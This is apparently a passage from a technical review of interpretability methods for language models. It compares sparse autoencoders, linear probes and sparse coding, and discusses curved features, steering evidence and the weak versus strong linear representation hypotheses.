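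Sometimes a latent represents a different concept from the one it seems to. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English. When they translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase. An English-only feature can still be one-dimensional and additive. A classifier that combined this latent with seven others also did badly in French. Removing the latents that seemed irrelevant improved its French AUC by only 0.024, so those latents were not the main problem.

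Curvature could still contribute. If the severity of harm followed a curve, an SAE might cover it with many latents, while a linear probe could separate one end from the other, but neither study shows that this happened. Smith and colleagues also consider that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. They now doubt that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new data.

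Some failures affect probes as well. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that reading features linearly takes more room than merely storing them as a sum. Suppose there are $m$ possible features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. With nonlinear decoding, a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(m/k)$ is enough. With linear decoding, the requirement is at least proportional to

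$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log(m/k)$$

Ignoring constants, this is about 22 times as many dimensions for $k = 100$.

A linear probe can fail even when the features add perfectly. For example, three features, each absent or present with strength 1, could have directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. A probe for the third can add the two coordinates and use a threshold of 1.2, since the features give sums of 1, 1 and 1.4 when they occur alone. But when the first two occur together without the third, the sum is 2 and the probe wrongly detects the third. No choice of weights and threshold works for all eight combinations of features, even though each combination produces a different vector.

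*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies this kind of failure, in which familiar features appear in new combinations. Linear probes and SAEs both failed on these combinations, but sparse coding, which solves for each input's coefficients, identified the hidden variables up to scaling. The paper's remedy keeps the linear model and improves dictionary learning and inference.

### Curves that are locally straight

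A common defence of linear dictionaries is that every smooth curve looks straight at a small enough scale, so enough atoms can always describe it. For reconstruction, this is correct. If straight segments connect $n$ evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, their greatest distance from the circle is

$$1-\cos\frac{\pi}{n}\approx\frac{\pi^2}{2n^2}$$

The error is 0.076 for eight points and 0.019 for sixteen. Bhalla and colleagues observed the same process in Llama 3.1 8B, where adding latents to a reconstruction filled in a concept's curve piece by piece. A feature with many dimensions can require an impractical number of atoms, but adding atoms still reduces the error.

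The argument fails when someone looks at only one atom's coefficient. Suppose eight atoms lie 45° apart on the circle and each point activates its two neighbours. The atom at 0° has a coefficient of 0.54 whether the point is at 22.5° or −22.5°. If the feature's intensity can vary, a point at exactly 0° with about half the normal intensity gives the same coefficient. Only the other coefficients can distinguish these cases. With sixteen atoms, each is active on an eighth of the circle, so a researcher who names an atom after the whole concept will find it inactive most of the time.

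Steering by changing only one atom's coefficient fails for a related reason. Moving a point from 0° to 45° requires lowering the first atom's coefficient to zero while raising the second's to 1. Raising only the second to 1 gives $(1.71, 0.71)$, which is at 22.5° and has length 1.85. Reaching 40° this way takes a coefficient of 7.4 and produces a vector about eight times too long. More atoms don't solve the problem, since with sixteen, adding 1 times the next atom gives a length of 1.96, even further from the circle.

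Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this geometry explains several complaints about SAEs. Steering with one latent is unreliable because it pushes the activation off the curve, automatic descriptions miss the meaning of an isolated piece of the curve, and training runs find different atoms because many sets can cover the same curve. This explanation is plausible for concepts known to be curved, but the "living room" latent shows that an SAE can also fall short for reasons unrelated to curvature.

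### Evidence on steering

The steering results are mixed. Smith and colleagues cite negative findings by Wu and colleagues. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a study by Farrell and colleagues in which fixing the values of SAE latents removed knowledge about bioweapons less effectively than simpler methods did. But Karvonen and colleagues found that when labelled data were scarce, disabling latents stopped a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) better than the baselines did. Smith and colleagues consider this a niche case with an unusually simple concept.

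*Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, and Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that SAEs steer well if researchers select the right latents. If better selection is enough, curvature was not the main cause of the earlier failures. When an SAE loses to a baseline that also adds one fixed direction, the result is not evidence against using single directions. A better test of curvature would compare changing one latent with changing a whole group in a coordinated way. Steering along the weekday ring is a test of this kind, but its smooth results came from interventions close to the model's output.

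### The weak and strong linear hypotheses

Finding many useful directions in a network doesn't show that it contains nothing else. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) separates two claims that researchers often state in the same words. The weak linear representation hypothesis is that some or many of the features a network uses are single directions, and the strong one is that all or the vast majority are.

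The probe for harmful intent fits the weak hypothesis. Experiments that change a model's behaviour by moving its activations along a direction are better evidence for it, because they show that the model uses the direction. No number of such examples can establish the strong hypothesis, because researchers tend to find what their methods are designed to detect.

Features with several dimensions count against the strong hypothesis, but it covers only "the vast majority" of features, so it allows a few exceptions, and nobody knows how common these are. The weekday ring is now a weak exception, because in Llama it looks like seven separate states, each of which could have its own direction. The curve for counting characters is a stronger exception. The magnitude code in small recurrent networks contradicts the strong hypothesis for those networks only. The SAE error floor isn't evidence for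 either side until researchers know its cause.

Smith treats the claim that each atom has a single, human-understandable meaning as a separate assumption. A network might use one direction to count the steps of an internal procedure, like a loop counter in a program. The strong hypothesis could then be true even if no collection of texts would reveal the atom's function. Poor descriptions of latents are therefore evidence against easy interpretability but not against linear representation.

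Smith also argues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't represent explicitly. For example, a chess program may rank one move above another because a long search through possible continuations gave that move a better average result. The program's state contains the ranking but may not contain the reason for it. Language models don't contain an explicit search of this kind, so the example shows only that such knowledge is possible.

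The difference between the two hypotheses matters most for safety claims. The weak hypothesis is enough for finding examples of worrying behaviour. But declaring a model safe because its list of features contains nothing dangerous requires that the strong hypothesis be true, the atoms be understandable, and the list be complete.

### Explaining a computation

A perfect dictionary might still leave a computation unexplained. Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, proposes judging an explanation of an activation space by whether someone could use it to build another space that works equally well. If the explanation lists every feature in plain language and adds only that the directions are random and nearly perpendicular, it leaves out the order of the weekdays around their ring. Supplying all the directions would restore the order, but only as part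 of a huge table of numbers that explains little.

The line-breaking attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku compare the character count with the line width by rotating one curve onto another, so the same operation works for every width. If each count and each width had an unrelated direction, the heads would have to learn every pairing separately. A list of atoms would not show this shortcut. However, ten atoms were enough to reconstruct the count curve closely, and clusters of atoms first led researchers to the weekday and month circles. A linear dictionary can therefore supply useful parts of an explanation, even if someone still has to work out how they fit together.

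*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) examines whether networks have structure beyond a "bag of features", a list of the features present without the relations between them. Suppose a dictionary has one atom each for red, blue, circle and square. A red circle with a blue square gives the same sum as a blue circle with a red square. A network that distinguishes the two scenes must store something more, such as the combination "red circle".

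One of Smith's objections to ever larger dictionaries is that they can memorise combinations and hide the simple rule behind them. With three colours and three shapes, six atoms are enough to describe a single object, but a larger dictionary might learn a separate atom for each of the nine combinations. The objection is less clear when two objects appear together, because the network may need those nine atoms to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. Reconstruction error alone can't show whether the six atoms or the nine match what the network represents.

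### Keeping a simple model that is wrong

The linear model can be worth keeping even where it is false, because a richer model may find structure that the network doesn't use. Mendel warns that a very nonlinear probe can do this, and recommends searching only for structure that the network itself could compute from its activations. Nonlinear probes for the Othello board succeeded partly by performing computation that better labels made unnecessary.

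Richer models have also brought uneven gains. The product terms in PolySAE seldom lowered reconstruction error. Blocks of atoms kept related values together but were harder to describe automatically. Researchers who use single atoms can at least check for known faults by testing whether a latent still works in another language, or whether its neighbours become active as a value changes.

If simplicity is an advantage, a linear probe is often a better choice than an SAE when the concept is known and labelled examples are available. An SAE is more useful for exploring data before anyone knows what to look for. Smith and colleagues point out that the SAE doesn't have to belong to the model under study. A researcher could use a smaller model's latents to find misleading patterns in a dataset, correct them, and then train a probe on a larger model.
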